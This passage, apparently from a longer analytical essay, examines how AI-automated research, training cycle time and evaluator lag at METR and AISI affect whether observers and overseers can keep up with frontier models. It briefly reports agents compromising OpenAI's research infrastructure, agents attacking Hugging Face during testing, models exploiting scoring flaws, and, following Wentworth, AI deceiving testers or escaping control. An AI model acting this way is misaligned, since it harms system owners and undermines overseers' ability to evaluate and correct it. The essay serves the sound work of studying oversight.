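The two calculations differ mainly in what they assume happened before AI took over the research. The first assumes that developers had already been shortening their runs as progress sped up. In the spreadsheet, software improves about ten times as fast as it did in 2025, but the first run still lasts 100 days. This would make sense if automation arrived suddenly, before developers had shortened their runs. Retraining would therefore slow progress most in a sudden takeoff.

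If software efficiency doubles every month, it improves about 4,000-fold in a year, and Sevilla and colleagues' formula gives a best run length of only about six weeks. Developers who saw that pace approaching would have good reason to abandon 100-day runs, so the 30-day column seems more realistic if automation is gradual.

The spreadsheet leaves out improvements that need no new base model, such as better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways of running a finished model. These could make progress much faster than in the retraining columns. In the first calculation, research also stops during training, although the two can overlap. On the other hand, Davidson assumes that developers can divide a training run among enough chips to finish it sooner, and says retraining could slow progress much more if they cannot. Neither calculation includes time to test a new model before it takes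 over the research.

### Computing power, people or ideas

Computing power for experiments is another possible bottleneck besides retraining. An AI system that thinks of an experiment in a minute still needs chips to run it. If research requires thinking and experiments in fairly fixed proportions, extra AI researchers would mostly wait for computing time. They would help much more if careful thought can replace many experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate this substitution from companies' past choices was inconclusive. They suggest asking research managers how much faster their research would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both.

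More computing power would shorten the queue, but it would not make each experiment finish sooner. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that some of the calculations in training have to wait for earlier ones. Shortening a single experiment therefore requires technical advances such as faster chips.

Trammell compares this to doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do so in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing changes. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", and includes systems that coordinate teams of AI agents. If these tools improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, progress could accelerate as standard economic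 models predict. If they improve more slowly, progress would accelerate more slowly too, or might settle at a higher but steady growth rate.

Trammell still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion. He proposes an experiment in which ever larger groups of agents work on the same training problem for a fixed time. The results would show how large a group can get before extra agents start to duplicate one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit.

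Others expect people to be the bottleneck. In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes how much a researcher gains from directing three or four agents. Some can get more out of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 tasks for agents every day. Agents built on the same model also tend to propose similar solutions. He expects the intuition of the best few researchers and the time experiments take to ultimately limit progress. Companies will also keep people in charge of billions of dollars' worth of computing. If a committee meets once a month to decide which idea gets the next large run, faster agents cannot bring that decision forward.

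Lambert's argument seems strongest for the near future, while people still assign the work. It is weaker once agents can set good tasks for one another, which he doubts will happen soon.

New ideas can also become harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could still keep accelerating if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They roughly calculate that progress would keep accelerating only if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive.

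The true figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Even if that were accurate and the whole gain came within those 16 points, productivity would have risen by about 9% per point, because 1.09^16 is roughly 4. But Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger. In a later note for METR, two of them write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

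This calculation leaves out cycle time. In the model, a better algorithm raises AI capability immediately, without anyone training a new system. A laboratory could therefore pass the 15% threshold and still accelerate slowly, because each improvement might take a year to produce the next.

### Adding cycle time to the model

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes this delay. He describes the feedback with a reproduction number, R, much like the number of new fissions that each fission caused in Fermi's reactor. It depends on three quantities:

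R = (research gain × share that gets through) / growing difficulty

The research gain is how much a more capable AI could speed up further research. Only a share of that gain gets through because, for example, a promising change may fail its tests or never reach the next model. The growing difficulty is how much harder further progress becomes as capability rises. The effect of a small improvement grows from one cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1.

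The length of the cycle does not affect whether R is above 1, but it limits how fast the effect can grow. The growth rate cannot exceed ln R divided by the delay between an improvement and its effect on later research, however much money or staff a laboratory adds. The table lists the shortest possible doubling times for the effect of one improvement, not for AI capability as a whole.

| R | One-year delay | Six-month delay | Three-month delay |
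|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7.3 years | 3.6 years | 1.8 years |
| 1.5 | 21 months | 10 months | 5 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |

Halving the delay halves the minimum doubling time. But a strong loop with a long delay can grow faster than a weak one with a short delay, as the bottom-left and top-right figures show. When R is only slightly above 1, growth is so slow that outsiders could mistake it for ordinary progress. Fast progress does not prove R is above 1, since a company can also speed up by buying more chips.

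Burtsev's main scenarios use a six-month delay, which he considers plausible but did not measure. He also had no direct estimates of the research gain. His scenarios therefore illustrate how the parts interact but cannot forecast dates.

In one scenario, three competing laboratories have a delay of 0.3 years but share little. In another, the delay is 0.5 years and effort is lower, but the laboratories learn a great deal from each other's work. Under these assumptions, the laboratories that share more get from roughly human-level AI to far beyond it in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for the others, so stronger sharing more than makes up for the slower cycle.

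### What the laboratories report

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

According to OpenAI, by mid-August agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. The median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. These figures measure use, so wasted hours count as much as productive ones.

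The number of experiments per active researcher also reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power grew a lot over the same period, which could explain part of the increase. Running more experiments at once also doesn't necessarily shorten the cycle.

People still spend time on tasks they give to agents. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents did very little high-level planning but were more helpful when something broke. Researchers posted fewer requests in one of the main channels for technical help, and one team stopped holding help sessions. This is some evidence of a shorter cycle, because a researcher whose experiment has failed can often fix it without waiting for a colleague.

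That July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it placed further restrictions on Astra because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the next week, Astra-class models used 59% less computing in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, but other models took up about 85% of the computing this freed. The restrictions therefore slowed work on Astra much more than they slowed the laboratory as a whole. Researchers evidently had other work ready to run, as one would expect if computing is scarce.

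Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also states that handing more of the development to AI is speeding up the company's work. According to Fortune (2026), Claude now writes over 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its software, and engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. But with more code to check, human review is now the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. An eightfold increase in code therefore does not make the cycle eight times as fast.

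Outsiders also doubt the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses, with low confidence, that AI speeds up their work about 1.55-fold. Spread over the same 16 index points, that would be less than 3% per point, far below the 15% threshold. Staff may find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without AI, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites earlier METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

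### Is the cycle getting shorter?

The evidence suggests that some parts of the cycle have sped up. Agents write code and fix broken experiments sooner, and researchers run more experiments. But full training runs grew longer in Epoch AI's data, and shorter runs would not reduce the time people take to review code and choose what to train.

Frequent releases cannot settle the question, since many may share a base model. Tests of what AI can do don't settle it either. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that such tests may not reflect how much research companies have automated, and they propose other measures, including the share of research spending that goes to machines instead of people. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* adds that nearly all the evidence comes from companies' patchy and voluntary disclosures.

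A laboratory could measure its cycle time directly by recording when researchers first tested each major improvement, when it entered a full training run, and when the resulting model led to the next improvement. OpenAI's September figures instead count agents' working hours, experiments and successful tasks, all of which could rise while the time between frontier models stayed the same.

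## Testing frontier models: whether observers can keep up

To find out how capable a laboratory's newest model is, outsiders have to run their own feedback loop. They gain access to the model, test it, analyse the results and publish them, and then companies or governments can respond. Every step adds to the observer lag. If the lag is longer than the time between new models, the published results always describe a model the laboratory has already surpassed.

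### What testers do with their time

METR, which has tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, measures them by their time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testers give an AI agent over a hundred software tasks and rate each task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. They then fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from that time. The 50% time horizon is the time at which the chance is one half. A two-hour time horizon means two hours of the person's work, which the agent usually finishes several times faster.

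A METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Staff set up access to the model, choose software that lets it use tools, and try it on a small set of practice tasks. Then they start six runs of each test task, about 1,000 runs. These would take about a day if nothing went wrong, but equipment fails and some tasks need repair. Software and people then search the runs for cheating, such as a model exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and several reviewers settle the final scores. Because the runs take up so little of this time, faster models would hardly shorten the evaluation.

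METR sometimes publishes results much later, and some models get none, because it has too few staff to cover every release. Its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon.

### Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a well-dated example, because METR and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, both tested it.

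- **7 April 2026:** Anthropic announced the model.
- **By 14 April:** AISI had published its results, which Willison (2026) discussed on his blog that day.
- **8 May:** METR added an early version of the model to its chart.
- **13 May:** AISI reported on a newer version.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives the April results. On expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. AISI had also built a simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI has been building such tests since 2023, which probably helped it publish within a week.

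A month later these figures were out of date. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer version completed the network attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed AISI's other simulation, an attack on industrial equipment, in three of ten. The rise from three successes to six on the network attack could be luck, since two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. The industrial result is better evidence of progress, because no model had completed that simulation before.

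How much a one-month lag matters depends on how soon the next model arrives. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February and Mythos Preview 11 weeks later. With intervals like these, a one-week lag leaves nearly the whole interval for a response, and a one-month lag leaves a little over half.

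By autumn the margin had gone. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's updated chart of 20 November included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. OpenAI had begun rolling out that model 78 days earlier, and had replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, three days before the chart appeared (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

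### Tests that wear out

Observers can also fall behind because their tests become too easy. Once a model solves nearly everything, its score no longer shows how much better it is than the last one. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most tasks behind the original time horizon took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones. It introduced a larger set early in 2026. By 5 March, Cotra, who works at METR, had called even that set nearly saturated. When METR added Mythos Preview on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

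*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next major update, was published on 20 November. It added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If the time horizon was doubling every four months, it roughly tripled in the six and a half months between the warning and the update, when METR had no reliable way to measure it.

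The uncertainty in a single result can be larger than the progress a delay hides. METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is over 12 times the bottom, a difference equal to more than 14 months of progress if time horizons double every four months. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used a different method to estimate Mythos Preview's time horizon at 87 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks could confirm.

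AISI's tests had a similar problem, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview's results therefore show that it could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access, but not whether it could attack well-defended ones. AISI expects that undefended networks will soon be too easy to show differences between the best models, and plans to build defended ones.

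A test result can also be too low because the testers stopped early. AISI let models process up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. A tester with a larger budget could have found greater abilities in the same model. Willison relays the conclusion that defenders will have to spend more on finding weaknesses than attackers spend on exploiting them.

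### What a delay hides

If a quantity doubles every D months and the latest published result is L months old, then

true level = observed level × 2^(L/D)

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 | 64 |

METR's older estimate was a doubling every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put the newer pace at about tenfold a year, which is a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Faisal gives the same doubling time for METR's November update, so the slowdown had not yet appeared.

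At this pace, a yearly publication is badly out of date before the next edition. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, a Transformer article by the International AI Safety Report's writers, makes this point about their own review of the evidence for governments. It also describes companies that released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. Acting before the evidence is complete is one way to cope with a lag, although some precautions may prove unnecessary.

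Readers can correct an old result by multiplying it by the factor in the table, but they need the right doubling time. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and the spring models exceeded that trend too. Someone updating a six-month-old result would multiply it by 1.7 using the eight-month estimate and by 2.4 using the 4.7-month one.

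Cotra made the same kind of mistake, although she allowed for some acceleration. In January 2026 she forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Less than two months later she considered that forecast much too conservative. By November the time horizon had reached a working week, or about 40 hours, which was the upper end of her range.

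The formula also describes a smooth curve, whereas models arrive one at a time. METR's estimate rose from about five hours for Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6. If testers always publish a month after release, outsiders see five hours for a month when the real figure is 12, then are up to date for six weeks until the next model arrives. The formula gives the average over the whole period, but on any one day outsiders are either a full model behind or up to date.

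### What the time horizon leaves out

Most test scores can rank models but cannot show how many times better one is than another, as *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues. A rise from 80% to 90% on a test might be trivial or enormous. The time horizon is meant to solve this problem by using a unit that people understand. The lag formula needs such a unit because "twice as capable" has no clear meaning without one.

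The same proportional increase in time horizon can represent different amounts of progress, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the time horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that every doubling in task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, so raising a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The pace of progress can therefore change while the doubling time stays steady, if models are crossing a range where longer tasks are only slightly harder, or one where they are much harder.

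The tasks, which come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, are also neater than most work because they include all the necessary instructions and a computer can score them. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, because the people who set the times did not know the projects either. Agents scored substantially lower when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

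Developers can train models directly on tasks that a computer can check, so results on these tasks may exaggerate general progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models but warned that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. METR's November update included some of that work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Newsroom America reports that the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

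In November, OpenAI reported internal data showing that its agents completed 46% of research tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those estimated to take four to eight hours. The best models complete about half of the METR tasks that would take a person a week of work. By that comparison, the time horizon on real research tasks is more than ten times shorter.

Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do, and that the gap is growing. He notes that the length of tasks agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. But OpenAI's figures show faster growth at lower success rates. In March its agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they completed a larger share of tasks twice as long,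 so the task length they could manage at a 23% success rate had more than doubled in seven months. The evidence therefore gives more reason to doubt the level of METR's chart than its trend.

### Models that outsiders have not seen

Measuring the lag from a model's announcement leaves out the time the company has already spent using the model internally. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine part of this earlier period. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses private data and interviews to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. METR published the assessment on 5 November.

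Anthropic kept training new models during those 12 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models whose training ended in July, August–September and September–October. It was finishing a new model every month or two, so Anthropic could complete about two in the time METR needed for one assessment.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is more uncertain than this interval suggests, because other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4.

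Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR included the most recent unreleased models. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who argues that the acceleration shows up only when these models are counted. If a doubled pace also halved the doubling time of the time horizon to two months, a two-month lag would hide growth by a factor of 2 instead of 1.4. METR's public chart does not show such a change, but it covers only public models.

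Warnings can reach the public even later than results. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It published this assessment on 5 November, 113 days later. A capability that doubles every four months would have almost doubled in that time.

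Slow testing was only part of the reason observers fell behind. Anthropic's public report in August described a large speedup from AI that had not yet reached a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version understated the acceleration overall. Even someone who read the public report carefully on the day it came out would have been too reassured.

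### When a correction comes too late

Knowing about an error is useful only if someone can still correct it. If shower water takes ten seconds to respond to the tap, the person in the shower will turn the tap too far, get scalded and then turn it too far the other way. A simple equation shows when such a delay makes control impossible.

Let x be the size of an error, such as how far an AI system's behaviour has moved from what its developers intended. Left alone, it grows at rate g. People correct it with strength k, but they respond to its size a time τ ago:

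dx/dt = g·x(t) − k·x(t − τ)

If the error changes slowly, its size a time τ ago was roughly x − τ·dx/dt. Substituting this and collecting the terms gives

(1 − kτ)·dx/dt = −(k − g)·x

The correction has to be stronger than the growth, so k must be greater than g. Even then, the error shrinks only if 1 − kτ is positive, so k must also be less than 1/τ. Both conditions can hold only if g is less than 1/τ, so **gτ must be less than 1**. An exact solution allows somewhat stronger corrections but gives the same limit on gτ.

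An error that doubles every D months grows at a rate g = ln 2 / D, so the delay has to be shorter than D / ln 2, or about 1.44 doubling times. At that limit, an uncorrected error is 2.7 times as large as the error people are responding to. For an error that doubles every four months, the limit is 5.8 months. The table uses the exact solution to show how much margin people have before they reach the limit.

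| Delay | Correction strengths that work, as multiples of the growth rate |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 to 8.4 |
| 3 months | 1 to 2.4 |
| 5 months | 1 to 1.2 |
| 6 months | none |

With a delay of one month, people can misjudge the growth rate badly and still bring the error under control. With a delay of five months, their correction must be almost exactly the right strength. If the delay is longer than 5.8 months, weak corrections let the error grow, and strong ones make it swing back and forth by growing amounts.

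This toy model describes errors, not capability. An AI model's time horizon may double every four months while its errors grow faster, more slowly or not at all, so 5.8 months is not a deadline for METR or AISI. The equation also assumes that people can see the error, measure its size and undo it.

### Releasing early or getting it right first

OpenAI has long favoured iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of gradually more capable models instead of waiting until a very powerful one is ready. It argues that real use exposes problems that laboratory tests miss, and that people and institutions can adapt while mistakes are still small. Frequent releases shorten the delay in the equation above, and each new model brings fewer surprises.

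Some events in 2026 support this view. When AISI found that Mythos Preview could take over weakly defended networks, it advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep logs, ordinary measures that were still worth taking at that level of ability. In July, agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating them. OpenAI reports that the work its researchers devoted to safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, and that much of the increase came after its response to the attack. But the attack happened during a test, so it shows the value of learning from failures more than the value of early release.

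In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) thinks the most dangerous problems are the ones that trial and error cannot fix. He accepts that trial and error works well in most technical fields, and reasons that if it also works for AI, people will probably survive. He therefore thinks safety research should concentrate on cases where it fails. Two of these were already familiar: a sudden jump in ability that leaves only one attempt, and an AI system that behaves well in order to deceive its testers. He adds several that require neither a sudden jump nor deception.

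**Hidden problems.** Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, so there are fewer messages but customers have the same trouble as before. He thinks training a model on people's ratings of its answers has a similar effect. It fixes some faults but also favours faults that the raters overlook, which makes the remaining ones harder to find.

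If someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage, the generator might work and the plans might spread without anyone asking whether it could easily become a bomb. More tests of how well it generates power would not reveal that risk.

Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but a laboratory test could not have shown how it would harm people over decades. A company that improved the fuel every week would not have learned about the damage any sooner.

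Wentworth borrows an example from Christiano of a goal that is hard to measure: helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice. Someone who just wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different arguments and see which ones work, but someone trying to help him decide has no such quick result to learn from.

These cases fall outside the correction equation. If nobody can see an error, k is zero, however often people run tests. With leaded petrol, τ was decades. Wentworth considers the objection that companies hide problems all the time and civilisation has survived. He answers that twentieth-century technology could rarely do enough damage to wipe out humanity.

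*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) explores a more hopeful possibility. Developers might start with a fairly capable AI system that is more or less under control and accepts correction in situations like those in its training, then move in careful steps towards one that accepts correction everywhere. The essay still calls trying to build a superintelligence this way reckless and likely to fail.

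The disagreement depends on how much early failures resemble later ones. A developer may have only one chance with the first system that could escape human control, but may still learn a great deal from weaker systems beforehand. Extra time helps if some of the fatal problems also appear in those weaker systems, or if researchers can think of the right questions before they need the answers. Faster releases help with errors that people can see and undo. Observers need different tests for the errors on Wentworth's list, not more frequent runs of the existing ones.

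### Ways to change the timing

Evaluators who work inside a laboratory can test each new model before its release without having to arrange access every time. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having such embedded evaluators. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, says METR's assessment was a separate project but illustrates why embedded evaluators are useful. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI has since announced that it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluation.

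Giving evaluators access does not guarantee that the public learns what they know. Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. Embedded evaluators can warn the company quickly, but everyone else has to trust their conclusions. Even evaluators inside the company need time, since METR's understanding of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times as it received more data.

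Saved checkpoints, which are copies of a model from different points in its development, let testers re-examine earlier versions, as Lenski's team does with its frozen bacteria. When AISI built its simulated network attack, it also ran older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it immediately had earlier results for comparison. Checkpoints could also help explain why METR's estimate of the acceleration was 1.9 for Anthropic's models but 1.4 for all developers together. METR raises the possibility that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which could be tested by running the older models again with today's methods. Developers can also return to an earlier checkpoint if a new model proves unsafe, but that does not undo anything the new model has already done.

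Under a staged release, a company gives a model to a few users before everyone else. Anthropic said Mythos Preview was too powerful for general release, and OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Astra to selected customers. Staged release gives testers and defenders a head start over most attackers. It can also lengthen the observer lag if the company keeps the model to itself for longer. During that time, the company can use the model for research while outsiders still judge progress by the previous one. The delay helps observers only if they are among the first to receive the model.

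Quicker measurements would help too. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI published how its base models' ability to predict text has changed over time, and suggested this as a way to track progress. A laboratory can compute such a score soon after training and does not need a new set of tasks each year. But the score, like the earlier curves that Gwern Branwen criticised, would not show when a model becomes useful or dangerous. OpenAI has also called for laws requiring laboratories to track and report signs that AI is speeding up its own development.

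Pauses help observers keep up by lengthening the developer's cycle. At a four-month doubling time, a two-week pause like OpenAI's that summer prevents about 8% growth. It also gives testers two weeks to catch up, compared with the 78 days between GPT-6 Astra's first rollout and METR's November chart. This assumes that testers keep working and that the developer does not move its computing power to other models, as OpenAI largely did when it restricted Astra in August. A pause in training also leaves existing models in use, so an error spreading through them can keep growing.

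Anthropic would have had to finish about half as many models that autumn to match the pace of a 12-week assessment. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. METR was then in the middle of its assessment, and its estimate for October was still about twice the earlier pace.
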